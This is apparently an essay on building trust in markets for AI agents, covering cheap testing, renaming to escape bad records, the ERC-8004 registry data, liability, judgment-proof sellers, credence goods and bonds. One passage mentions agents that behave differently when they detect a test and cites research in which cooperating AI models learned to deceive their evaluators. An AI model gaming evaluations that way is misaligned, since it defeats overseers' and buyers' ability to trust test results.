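Test jobs are much cheaper for agents than for people. At $12 per million tokens, the 25,000 tokens that GPT-5.2 used on an average MarketBench task would cost 30 cents, so 200 attempts would cost $60. Pallais would have paid the same amount to hire two workers for ten hours each at the top wage in her experiment. Someone must still write the tasks and make sure the checks are sound, which may cost far more than the attempts. Once the tasks exist, every new agent can take them, so newcomers no longer depend on a first customer willing to take a risk.

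A buyer can also give two agents identical jobs, which is rarely possible with builders. Suppose one agent solves 90% of tasks and another solves 80%, with 12% solved only by the better agent and 2% only by the worse one. Telling them apart then takes about 100 shared tasks, compared with 200 jobs each if the jobs were different. A buyer can just as easily repeat one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each combination of agent and model 52 times on a single coding task.

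Agents can keep complete logs of what they did, so a reviewer can find faults that don't show in the result. Rabanser and colleagues used logs from τ-bench to check, for example, whether an agent had verified a customer's identity before changing a booking. But not every buyer can see such logs. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues studied, 10 showed detailed records of their actions and another six showed summaries of their reasoning.

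Cheap testing also makes it easier for operators to mislead buyers. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will complete at least 18 of 20 jobs about a fifth of the time. An operator that runs ten sets of 20 jobs and publishes only the best has a 90% chance of showing that result. Buyers can trust a trial more if someone other than the operator chooses the tasks, or if the operator has to announce each trial in advance and publish every outcome.

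Developers currently disclose little that would help build a track record for their agents. Staufer and colleagues found performance results for only nine of the 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety report about the agent itself. In Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, Staufer said that many developers concentrate on the underlying model and disclose little about the agents built on it. The researchers counted only public information up to the end of 2025, so some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

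A test is also a poor guide if the agent behaves differently during tests. The operator may recognize a standard test job and assign it a better model or more computing time than a paying customer would get. The agent may also respond to signs of a test. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which AI models working together learned to deceive the systems that evaluated them. Builders can deceive an inspector too, but an operator can automate the deception and apply it to every test. A market could make this harder by hiding test jobs among ordinary paid ones, using new tasks that resemble customers' requests and paying the usual price for them.

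## When a bad record can be abandoned

Even if a market tests agents fairly and records every failure, an operator can retire an agent with a bad record and register it again under another name. Economists call this whitewashing. A builder can do the same by closing one company and opening another, but he has to file paperwork, and old customers may recognize him. An operator can rename an agent in seconds, and the new name doesn't have to be linked to the old one.

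### Why honest newcomers pay dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a community of strangers loses when its members can change names freely. In the model, people meet in random pairs once per period and can see everything that has happened under each other's current names. If both behave well, each gains 1. A person who cheats a well-behaved partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A fixed share of people leaves after each period, and newcomers replace them.

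With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain if people cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and treat everyone else well, including newcomers. A cheater gains an extra 1 unit now but loses 2 in the next meeting, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 50% chance of leaving before then.

If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The only way to deter this is to treat newcomers as badly as known cheats. Friedman and Resnick describe a convention in which established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will soon be established themselves. If 10% of people leave each period, established members must cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the community loses about 5% of its possible gains. If 20% leave, it loses about 11%. A market in which operators constantly launch new agents would therefore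 lose more from free names than one with less turnover.

Dues take milder forms in real markets. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and sellers waited for new buyers' checks to clear before shipping. When two people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation sent his card first and risked getting nothing back. Shapiro's newcomer does good work for the price of poor work, which is also a form of dues.

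If a large community distrusted newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated, honest newcomers would still face distrust nearly all the time, because somebody would trigger it by mistake in almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues. One person's cheating hardly changes how such a community treats newcomers, so only the gap between a newcomer's prospects and an established member's can deter it. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established members. Making newcomers start with small jobs wastes more, because nobody receives what they give up. Outside the model, though, small jobs let buyers learn about a newcomer's skill at little risk.

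Friedman and Resnick study people who know how to behave well but need a reason to do so. Easy renaming also makes it harder for buyers to judge skill. Suppose new agents succeed on 80% of jobs, renamed agents succeed on 40%, and there are equal numbers of each. A buyer who can't tell them apart should expect a 60% success rate from either, so the new agent has to lower its price. The operator of the renamed agent may sincerely believe that its latest update fixed the problem.

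An operator can also start with many names and keep only those that get good records by luck, just as it can run many trials and publish the best. Free names complicate the remedy that Pallais tested for the cold-start problem, because a sponsor who pays for every newcomer's first job would also pay each time a failed agent came back under a new name.

### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

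A market could charge for each new name instead of letting members mistreat newcomers. The fee has to outweigh what a cheat gains, and Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee suits everyone. In their example, 10% of people leave each period, and a dollar matters only a hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor. A fee high enough to stop a rich person from cheating and returning under a new name is worth about 111 units to a poor person, who can expect to gain at most 10 units from the community before leaving. The fee therefore keeps poor people out. Operators of AI agents, who range from students to large companies, may differ just as much in wealth.

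Distributing the fees among the members would return the money on average, but it would give people a reason to stay after losing interest. Those who expected a short stay would still lose money.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an issuer gives to each person at most once for a given community. People can still use ordinary names, but others treat anyone who does so as they would a cheat, so people who intend to behave well choose the lasting identifier. Newcomers who use it then don't have to accept poor treatment while they build a record.

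The issuer must know who has already received an identifier, but it doesn't have to know which one. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a person writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real signature. The issuer checks that she has not had an identifier before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which she can show to others as proof that the name is valid. A cryptographic method called a blind signature does the same with encryption keys. The issuer could guess who owns a name from when it first appears, so a careful user waits a random time before using it. Someone who borrows other people's real identities can still obtain several names.

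### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

The amount an agent could steal grows with its reputation, while an entry fee stays fixed. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem. In the model, an agent's reputation consists of its average score and the depth of the record behind that score, which together determine v, the value buyers entrust to the agent in each period. A better score attracts more business when a long record supports it, and a score with no record attracts none.

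In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on every dollar buyers entrust to it and decides how much to spend on quality. Spending on quality raises its later score. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of that money, pays a fixed cost κ to get back into business, and continues with a damaged record or under a new name. In practice, the operator would usually make this choice and keep the proceeds.

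A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees the agent would lose by cheating and the amount it could take today. Suppose the agent earns a 5% fee, can take half of what it handles, and loses $100 by starting again under a new name, net of what that name will earn. The table compares the gain from cheating with the present value of the fees from staying honest, assuming an honest agent's business stays at the same level.

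| Value entrusted per period | Gain from cheating | Honest fees, if a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today | Honest fees, if it is worth 85 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$50 | $100 | $33 |
| $1,000 | $400 | $1,000 | $333 |
| $10,000 | $4,900 | $10,000 | $3,333 |

At 95 cents, cheating never pays, and a better reputation makes it less attractive. At 85 cents, the agent stays honest while it handles little money but gains by cheating once it handles more than $600 per period. An operator might value future fees this little if it expects better models to make its agent obsolete soon. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change very slowly, temptation rises with reputation if

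θ > f/(1 − β),

where β is the value today of a dollar next period. With these fees, the turning point is a β of 0.9.

Klein and Leffler warned that reputation fails when a cheat can quickly take on many more jobs, and here the good reputation brings in those extra jobs.

### How large a stake would have to be

Gatta and colleagues add a stake, which the agent pledges in advance and loses if it cheats. Let k be the stake as a share of v, and let a be the cost of tying up one dollar for one period. Ignoring the cost of quality, cheating now brings (θ − k)v − κ in the current period, and honest work brings fv − akv. The two are equal when

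k = (θ − f − κ/v)/(1 − a).

With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, a = 0.02 and no re-entry cost, the stake is about 46% of the value handled. An agent entrusted with $1,000 would pledge $459. If it cheated, it would take $500 and lose the stake, for a net gain of $41. If it worked honestly, it would earn a $50 fee and pay $9 to tie up the stake, which also leaves $41. With a larger stake, even an agent that gave no weight to its future would gain more by being honest. Gatta and colleagues set v at its highest possible level, so the same percentage is enough for agents with less business.

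This comparison leaves out the future income that an honest agent keeps, so it usually overstates the stake needed. In one numerical example, the agent could take 70% of what it handled, earned a 6% fee, and valued a dollar next period at 90 cents. The one-period formula gives a stake of about 61%, but when reputations changed slowly, a stake of 30% or less was enough to make honesty the better choice at every level of reputation.

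Two other omissions have the opposite effect. The formula ignores the cost of good work, and the model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. The results that assume slow change also become less accurate as each new outcome counts for more. Temptation may then rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others.

If tying up a dollar for a period costs more than 1 − β, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting to an agent with a lot of business, because the stake takes up a large part of the fee for honest work. In the slow-change case, this never makes an honest agent start cheating as long as honest work stays profitable. But a larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to spend money on quality, because the extra business from a better score is worth less to them. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

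### Whether a forced restart deters more than a lower score

Gatta and colleagues argue that forcing a cheat to start again under a new name deters cheating more than letting it continue with a lower score. They prove this for cases where the damaged record is still worth more than a fresh one, assuming that the value of future business at each level of reputation stays fixed. Their numerical results, which drop that assumption, generally agree.

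The lower score in these results is a mild punishment. Suppose an agent's score and the depth of its record are both 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each period's result counts for 10% of the new figures. Under the formulas behind the results, the agent would lose about 5% of its business after one theft. If it switched to a new name, it would start with only about 1% of the old name's business.

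An agent free to choose would keep its old name unless buyers reacted so strongly that a new one would attract more business. Because it would choose whichever name left it better off, a restart adds deterrence only if the market can close the old name. Even then, the cheat is treated no worse than a newcomer. To punish it more, the market needs names that the operator can't replace. The result therefore supports expelling cheats, but not making names easy to replace.

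An operator whose agent fails through overconfidence has the same reason to abandon a bad record as a dishonest operator does. Once the agent's record is worse than a blank one, a new name will bring in more business. When operators switch names, buyers lose the records that would warn them most clearly.

### A public register with free names

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent cheaply. It proposes three public registries to help agents deal with strangers. The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a description of its services. The reputation registry collects clients' feedback. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks, for example by validators who repeat a job and risk a stake of their own. The proposal leaves it to others to turn feedback into scores and to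 reward or punish validators.

The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and feedback on the three chains up to May 13.

| Chain | Registered agents | Share with a valid file that lists a service | Feedback records | Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs |
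|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file listing a service. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations but little use.

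In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task authorized the client to rate it. The version now in use lets anyone except the agent's owner or authorized operators post feedback, without proving they hired the agent. The owner can get around that exclusion by opening another wallet, the account that holds a user's funds. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or task.

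The feedback also has no common scale. The same field can hold a score out of 100, a yes or no, or an agent's revenue in dollars. The standard's built-in summary averages whatever the user selects, so a single extreme record can change the result completely. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero.

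Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as probable fakes when their first funds came from the same source. Some of them may be genuine, because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same service. But the largest groups with a shared source also moved from agent to agent, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks like automated feedback. The flagged feedback didn't always help the agents it rated. For agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum and raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

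The validation registry was not operating on any of the three chains during the study. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation registries as deployed.

These figures come from a young market with very little money in it. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, while a false rating cost about a quarter of a cent. Larger payments would attract more fraud but also give buyers more reason to ignore feedback from people who had never paid. The study doesn't measure how often operators abandon badly rated agents.

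An operator can also sell an agent's identity, because the registry issues it as a transferable token. The feedback stays attached to the token, so a poor agent can take over a good record. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Tadelis in which sellers trade names. In one, less skilled sellers acquire the names of more skilled ones, so a name reveals less about skill. In the other, retiring sellers have a reason to behave well to the end because they can sell a good name.

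### Tying an agent to a lasting identity

A once-in-a-lifetime identifier works for people because they cannot copy themselves, but an operator can copy its agent, so the lasting identity has to belong to the operator. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity link the operator to the service's address, the version of the model or software, the wallet it may use, the tasks it may perform, and evidence of its past behavior. A market could also list every agent an operator has retired, with its results, so that buyers would see a bad record even if the operator's current agent was new.

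A market can check operators' legal identity before listing their agents, as banks do with new customers. Gatta and colleagues note that platforms with such checks can penalize misconduct through exclusion and legal liability. But an operator may be a company, and people can form a new company much more easily than they can change their own legal identity, so the check has to identify the people who control the company.

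Other methods require less of the operator. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers who share a source of funds and limiting each group's influence. A market could also use a shared source of funds to connect a new agent with an old one. *AgentValve* limits fake identities through a network in which members extend limited trust to one another. Creating more fake names does not increase the total trust that honest members extend to them.

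| Method | What discourages a fresh start | Cost to privacy | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free names with dues | Lower prices or worse terms at first | None | All of them pay |
| Entry fee for each name | The fee | Little | Operators with little money or business stay out |
| Verified operators | The record follows the owner | The market knows who runs each agent | They need documents and must wait for approval |
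| One anonymous identifier per operator | The issuer refuses a second one | The issuer knows who has an identifier but not which one | They must prove who they are once |
| Grouping by source of funds | The new wallet joins the old group | Others can see which wallets are connected | They may share a group with a cheat |
| Trust network | A new name has no trust yet | Others may learn who trusts whom | They need an established member's trust |

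An anonymous identifier preserves an agent's reputation and gives up little privacy, but it would make liability harder to enforce. A buyer who suffered a loss would know the agent's entire record but have nobody to sue. Operators whose identities are verified can be held liable as well as lose their reputation.

Whoever runs the market also has to decide how widely one identity applies. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a person should have one identifier for eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies, for all of eBay, or for every auction site. A wider scope provides more history and makes a bad record harder to escape, but it connects activities that people may have good reason to separate. Their example is a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys. Similarly, an operator of AI agents might not want its customers to know that it also works for their competitors.

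Permanent identities can be too harsh on operators that have improved. An operator that replaces a bad model with a good one would still be judged on the old model's failures. Giving less weight to results from before the change can reduce this problem, and buyers can do the same after any update.

De Rossi and colleagues propose matching security to the value at risk in a task, which could be anything from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. A market could accept free names for jobs where a failure costs a few cents and require a verified operator for larger ones. It would also have to limit the total value of work that one name can hold at a time, since an operator could otherwise collect many small payments and disappear. An operator could still spread the jobs over a thousand free names, so buyers would have to keep each payment small enough that they can afford to lose it.

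## Liability for failed work

Sellers can be made to pay for failed work if whoever is responsible for them can be identified. This liability affects even a seller with no record to protect and no plan to return, because the payment reduces what it earns from the current job.

### What damages do to a bid

Suppose a job is worth $60 to the buyer. Seller A spends $10 on an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Seller B spends $5 and succeeds 60% of the time. Hiring A creates an expected surplus of 0.9 × $60 − $10, or $44, and hiring B creates $31. The buyer should hire A but doesn't know either seller's chance of success.

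If the buyer pays only for success, A breaks even at a price of $11.11 and B at $8.33, so a buyer who takes the lowest price hires the wrong seller. A money-back guarantee has the same flaw, because it refunds the price of a failed job but doesn't compensate the buyer for the value they missed.

Now suppose the buyer pays in advance and the seller owes the full $60 if it fails. A seller with cost c and chance of success p then breaks even at

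b = c + (1 − p) × 60.

This is $16 for A and $29 for B. The buyer ends up with either a finished job worth $60 or $60 in cash, and can therefore choose on price alone. The $13 gap between the bids equals the difference in expected surplus, and this holds for any pair of sellers, because the formula also gives

b = 60 − (60p − c),

which is the value of the job minus the seller's expected surplus. The lowest break-even bid always comes from the seller who creates the most.

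Sellers who know their chances also have a reason to bid honestly if the winner is paid the next-lowest bid. A would receive $29 and keep $13. If A bid below its break-even price, any extra jobs it won would lose money, and a bid above that price could only make it miss profitable jobs.

### A seller who is wrong about itself

Suppose B sincerely believes that it succeeds 95% of the time. It therefore adds only $3 for damages, bids $8 and wins. If it receives its own bid, it earns $3 on each success and loses $57 on each failure, an average loss of $21 per job. The buyer gains $52, which is $8 more than she would have gained from A, so she and B together are $13 worse off than if A had done the work. If B received A's bid of $16 instead, its average loss would be $13, equal to the combined loss.

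Damages make B's overconfidence much more expensive. With payment on success, B would have bid $5.26 and lost $1.84 per job. When it owes damages, it loses an average of $21 per job, or $210 over ten typical jobs with six successes and four failures.

Expensive failures give B no more information than cheap ones. It sees six successes in ten jobs whether each failure costs $5 or $57, although the larger sum may get more attention. A seller that hardly reacts to losses, like GPT-4.1, will leave the market only when it runs out of money, unless its operator notices the losses first and raises its bids.

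### When a test is worth its price

B could find out how good it is before it bids. Suppose it thinks its success rate is 95% but admits a 10% chance that the true figure is 60%. A's bid sets the price at $16. B earns $8 per job if its rate is 95% and loses $13 if it is 60%. A perfect test would let B stay out in the bad case, so it is worth a price t if

t < d × L × n,

where d is the chance that B is wrong, L is the loss it would avoid on each job, and n is the number of jobs to which the result applies. The test is worth $1.30 for a single job and $130 for a hundred.

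This formula applies when B would bid without a test. If B thought the bad case more than 38% likely, it would not bid, and the test would be valuable because a good result could change B's mind. At even odds, the test would be worth half of $8, or $4 per job. In both cases, the test's value is the chance that its result changes B's decision, multiplied by the gain from that change.

Real tests can give wrong results. Suppose B tries ten practice jobs at $5 each and enters the market only if at least eight succeed. A seller with a 60% success rate would pass 17% of the time, and one with a 95% rate would fail about 1% of the time. With B's original 10% doubt, these errors reduce the test's value from $1.30 to about $1.00 per job. The $50 test pays for itself if B expects more than fifty jobs before its abilities change, which for an AI agent may mean before the next update.

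B has a reason to test its own ability under liability, but not under payment on success. At A's pay-on-success price of $11.11, B would make a profit even with a 60% success rate, so the test result could not change its decision. But even under liability, a seller that feels certain its success rate is 95% sets d at zero and will not pay for any test. The sellers who most need to learn their own ability may therefore be the least willing to pay for a test.

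B could also examine each job before bidding. If this reliably showed which 60% of jobs it could do, B would earn $11 on each of those at a price of $16, and examining a job would be worth up to $6.60. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that current AI agents learn little about which jobs they can do from looking at the code.

### Sellers with little to lose

All of this assumes that B can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when people cannot pay for the losses they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning that raising damages beyond his assets does not deter him further.

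Suppose B knows that it succeeds 60% of the time but has only $10 to lose. It adds 40% of $10 to its cost, bids $9 and beats A. The buyer thinks she has secured $60 of value for $9, but after paying B she gains only $31 on average.

| Winning seller | Bid | Seller's expected profit | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, able to pay in full | $16.00 | $0 | $44.00 |
| B, believes 95%, able to pay in full | $8.00 | −$21.00 | $52.00 |
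| B, knows it succeeds 60%, has $10 to lose | $9.00 | $0 | $31.00 |
| B, believes 95%, has $10 to lose | $5.50 | −$3.50 | $34.50 |

An informed B underbids A whenever it has less than $27.50 to lose. Even a seller that takes the money, does no work and forfeits $10 would break even at a bid of $10, so it could underbid A.

Overconfidence and limited assets both lower a seller's bid. An informed B with only $7.50 to lose would bid $8, the same as a B that believes it succeeds 95% of the time and can pay in full. But when the work fails, the overconfident seller with enough money compensates the buyer, while the seller without it leaves her with most of the loss. If B is overconfident and also has few assets, its average loss falls from $21 to $3.50, so it can stay in business longer and has less reason to question its ability.

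A seller's assets also have to cover all its jobs at once. An operator with $600 could pay in full for ten failures, but if it runs 100 copies of an agent and they all fail at the same time, it has $6 for each buyer.

Shavell distinguishes taking too little care in an activity from taking up an activity that isn't worth its risks. In his example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then also spend too little on running it safely. Insurance would cover the losses beyond a seller's assets, but judgment-proof sellers have less reason to buy it. An insurer would need $24 to cover B's expected damages in full, and $20 of that would pay for losses that B, with its $10, would never bear.

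A market could admit only sellers with at least $60. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about both care and entry but may also exclude people who should take part. A seller like A, with $20 in assets, would have to stay out even though its expected damages are only $6 per job. A bond, which a seller pledges before starting work, can at least ensure that the promised money exists.

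### Paying for every failure or only for carelessness

Under strict liability, a seller owes damages for every failure, while under a negligence rule it owes them only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell defines the right level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected loss.

Suppose B could spend another $4 on a review that raises its chance of success from 60% to 70%. The review is worthwhile because it prevents $6 of expected loss. Under strict liability, B would do the review if it could pay damages in full. But if B has only $20 to lose, the review saves it just $2 in expected damages, so B skips it. Under negligence, the review frees B from liability, saving it 40% of $20, or $8, so B does it.

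Under strict liability, the review is worth its cost to B only if B has at least $40 to lose. Under negligence, $10 is enough. Shavell proves in general that a negligence rule can produce proper care at levels of wealth where strict liability doesn't.

But under a negligence rule, bids no longer reflect how often careful sellers fail, because sellers who take the required care don't expect to pay damages. If both sellers take that care, A bids $10 and B, with its review, bids $9. A buyer who chooses on price then gets B, which creates $33 of surplus, instead of A, which creates $44. Somebody also has to decide what proper care was, which is difficult if the buyer cannot follow the work, whereas strict liability requires only a way to tell success from failure.

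Overconfidence weakens both rules. A seller that expects to fail 5% of the time expects to owe at most $3 per job, so it won't spend $4 on a review to avoid liability, even if it could pay the full $60.

### Damages that miss the loss

The seller may not know what a failure would cost the buyer, and a court may find it hard to work out afterwards. The parties can avoid a dispute over the amount by fixing a sum in the contract, such as an amount for each day a building is late. These agreed damages are easy to apply, but a badly chosen sum changes which seller wins the contract and how carefully that seller works.

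If the sum is below about $16.67 per failure, the careless seller regains its advantage. At $15, for example, A would bid $11.50 and B $11. A would win at $30, but even then B would skip its $4 review because it would gain only $3 from it.

Setting the sum too high favors excessive caution. Suppose seller C spends $20 and succeeds 99% of the time, creating $39.40 of surplus on average. If the sum is the correct $60, C bids $20.60 and loses to A. If it is $120, C bids $21.20 and beats A's bid of $22, although A would create $4.60 more surplus. The buyer would also be $60 better off if the job failed than if it succeeded, which gives her a reason to provide poor instructions or reject good work.

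High damages can keep useful sellers out of the market. If B is the only seller and owes $180 for a failure, it has to ask for $77. A buyer who doesn't know how often B fails sees a price above the value of the job and may refuse, although hiring B would create $31. MarketBench's $2 penalty may have had a similar effect on GPT-5.2, which won few tasks because it was too pessimistic about its chances of success.

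Raising damages doesn't make the overconfident seller less competitive, because it expects to avoid nearly all of them. With damages of $60, the version of B that believes it succeeds 95% of the time underbids A by $8. With damages of $180, it underbids A by $14, bidding $14 against A's $28. The higher damages mostly raise the price of the seller that estimates its risk correctly.

### When buyers cannot tell what they needed

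Liability also depends on someone noticing the failure. Economists call a repair a credence good if the customer can see the result but can't judge whether she got the repair she needed. A mechanic may do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested remedies for these problems in a laboratory market with 936 participants.

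Each customer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one cost 6. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the customer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Sellers set their prices first, and customers then decided whether to trade. If they didn't trade, both sides received 1.6 points. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds.

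The experiment varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they actually provided. In the reputation condition, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, but learned nothing about how those sellers had treated others. Under competition, customers could choose among the four sellers.

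The table shows results without competition. The gain is measured relative to what everyone would have earned by not trading.

| Condition | Trades made | Share of possible gain achieved | Customers needing the expensive treatment who got the cheap one | Customer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
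| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

Customers earned more than the 1.6 points they could have had by staying away only when sellers were liable. They also paid more with liability, an average of 7.8 points per trade compared with 7.1 without any safeguards.

Verifiability should have worked too, but only about 4% of sellers' price pairs under it had equal margins on the two treatments. With equal margins, a seller has no reason to provide the wrong treatment. For example, one who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one earns 4 either way. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which makes the cheap treatment twice as profitable. Even with equal margins, sellers often provided the expensive treatment unnecessarily, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some did so because they disliked earning less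 than their customers.

Reputation brought in more customers and reduced overcharging from 88% of the cases where it was possible to 62%, but it did not improve the treatment customers received. Dulleck and colleagues point out that cheating could go unnoticed in their market, whereas customers always discovered it in experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where reputation had large effects. A customer who needed the cheap treatment was satisfied with a seller who never provided any other. Letting customers share their experiences might have helped, but the experiment did not test that.

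Even without other safeguards, competition lowered prices and increased trade to 73%, but it did not make sellers more honest. Competition and liability together raised the share of the possible gain that was realized to 92%, but prices fell so far that sellers earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market.

These results overstate what a duty to pay damages could achieve. The software prevented insufficient treatment, so nobody had to prove a failure, go to court or collect from a bankrupt seller. Sellers also knew exactly what each customer needed without paying for a diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows what happens when sellers who can do the job must do it, but it did not test sellers who misjudge their own ability. Dulleck and colleagues note that imperfect diagnosis combined with liability gives sellers a reason to do too much, as when a doctor orders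 an unnecessary treatment for fear of a lawsuit. They add that strict liability is hard to apply when the outcome also depends on the customer's behavior or is hard to prove, as with pain.

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with AI models in place of the students, and the results depend partly on the goals the models are given.

### Guarantees in a market with reputations

eBay provides evidence from real trade. The site already gave badges to sellers with good records when it added a program to protect buyers. Hui and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that the extra price buyers paid for a badge then fell, which makes sense if a protected buyer has less to fear from an unknown seller. Sellers' quality rose, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. Hui and colleagues estimate that the program increased total welfare by 2.9%.

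The two improvements correspond to more effort and better selection. The smaller premium for a badge also helps honest newcomers, who lose less business when they have no record. But established sellers now have less to lose from a bad record, so the guarantee has to provide part of the discipline that reputation used to provide.

Protection seems to have worked less well on Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay, where Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) report that stronger protection was associated with less favorable evaluations. They argue that buyers who feel protected trade more freely, which can attract dishonest sellers and encourage more cheating. A guarantee should deter cheating only to the extent that the cheating seller pays for it. If the site pays, or the seller can disappear before the claim arrives, the guarantee makes buyers less careful without giving sellers a reason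 to take more care.

A study of car auctions on eBay also suggests that liability and reputation partly replace each other. In *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, Che, Katayama and colleagues found that a warranty raised the price of a car, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation. Professional dealers gained less from a warranty than private sellers did.

### When liability may not be worth its cost

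If reputation already gives sellers most of their incentive to take care, adding liability may cost more than it achieves. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make this argument about manufacturers' liability to their customers in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. They point out that customers can severely punish makers of dangerous products without going to court. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly. Safety regulators also watch widely sold products closely.

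Lawsuits are expensive, too. For each dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident, the two sides spend on average more than a dollar in legal expenses. If every failure led to a claim at that rate, hiring seller A would mean expected damages of $6 and at least $6 in legal expenses, which would reduce the surplus from $44 to $38 at most. That is still better than the $31 the buyer would get from seller B if she chose badly without liability. But if A's track record would have led her to A anyway, the legal expenses don't improve her choice. Agreed damages that a market pays out automatically would avoid much of this expense.

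Polinsky and Shavell also cite studies of small aircraft. Manufacturers' spending on liability and legal defense grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. In a broader study, Priest found that expanding product liability had no visible effect on accident rates, but the study used general categories of accidents and could have missed a small improvement.

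Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) defended product liability in reply to Polinsky and Shavell, who then responded. Goldberg and Zipursky object to treating this law as merely a second-rate form of regulation or insurance. They argue that it also lets injured people hold those who wronged them to account, a benefit that a comparison of accident rates and legal costs leaves out.

Liability and reputation can also reinforce each other. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a lawsuit may reveal a danger that customers and regulators had missed, leading to lost sales or new rules. Where this happens, some of the discipline that appears to come from reputation depends on the possibility of suing.

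Their skepticism applies mainly to widely sold products. Liability adds more when a product has few buyers, because the press and regulators pay less attention to it. It also adds more when harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace. They say the same method could be used to assess services, but might lead to different conclusions. A popular AI model may be like a widely sold drug, while one operator's specialized agent, with a few dozen customers, is closer to a space heater made by a small local factory.

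The case for liability is even stronger when the victims are not the seller's customers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of fishermen harmed by an oil spill, who cannot punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere. A coding agent that leaks the personal data of its buyer's clients also harms people who are not its customers, and the buyer may still give it a good rating.

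## Bonds, escrow and stakes

A seller with $10 can promise to pay $60 if its work fails, but nobody can collect the other $50. With a bond, the seller puts up the money before starting work and forfeits it if the work fails or the seller misbehaves. The buyer doesn't have to find the seller, sue it or hope that it still has the money. Bonds could therefore suit AI agents, whose operators may be anonymous and whose jobs are often too small to justify a lawsuit.

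### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a builder can save an amount g by leaving out the waterproof membrane, and the homeowner will catch him with probability q. With a bond of B, skimping gains him g and costs him qB on average, so he does the job properly if

B ≥ g/q.

If a seller saves $50 by skimping and the buyer catches one case in five, the bond must be at least $250 to offset his gain. A $50 bond would equal the gain but cost him only $10 on average. If the buyer inspected more carefully and caught half of all skimping, a $100 bond would be enough.

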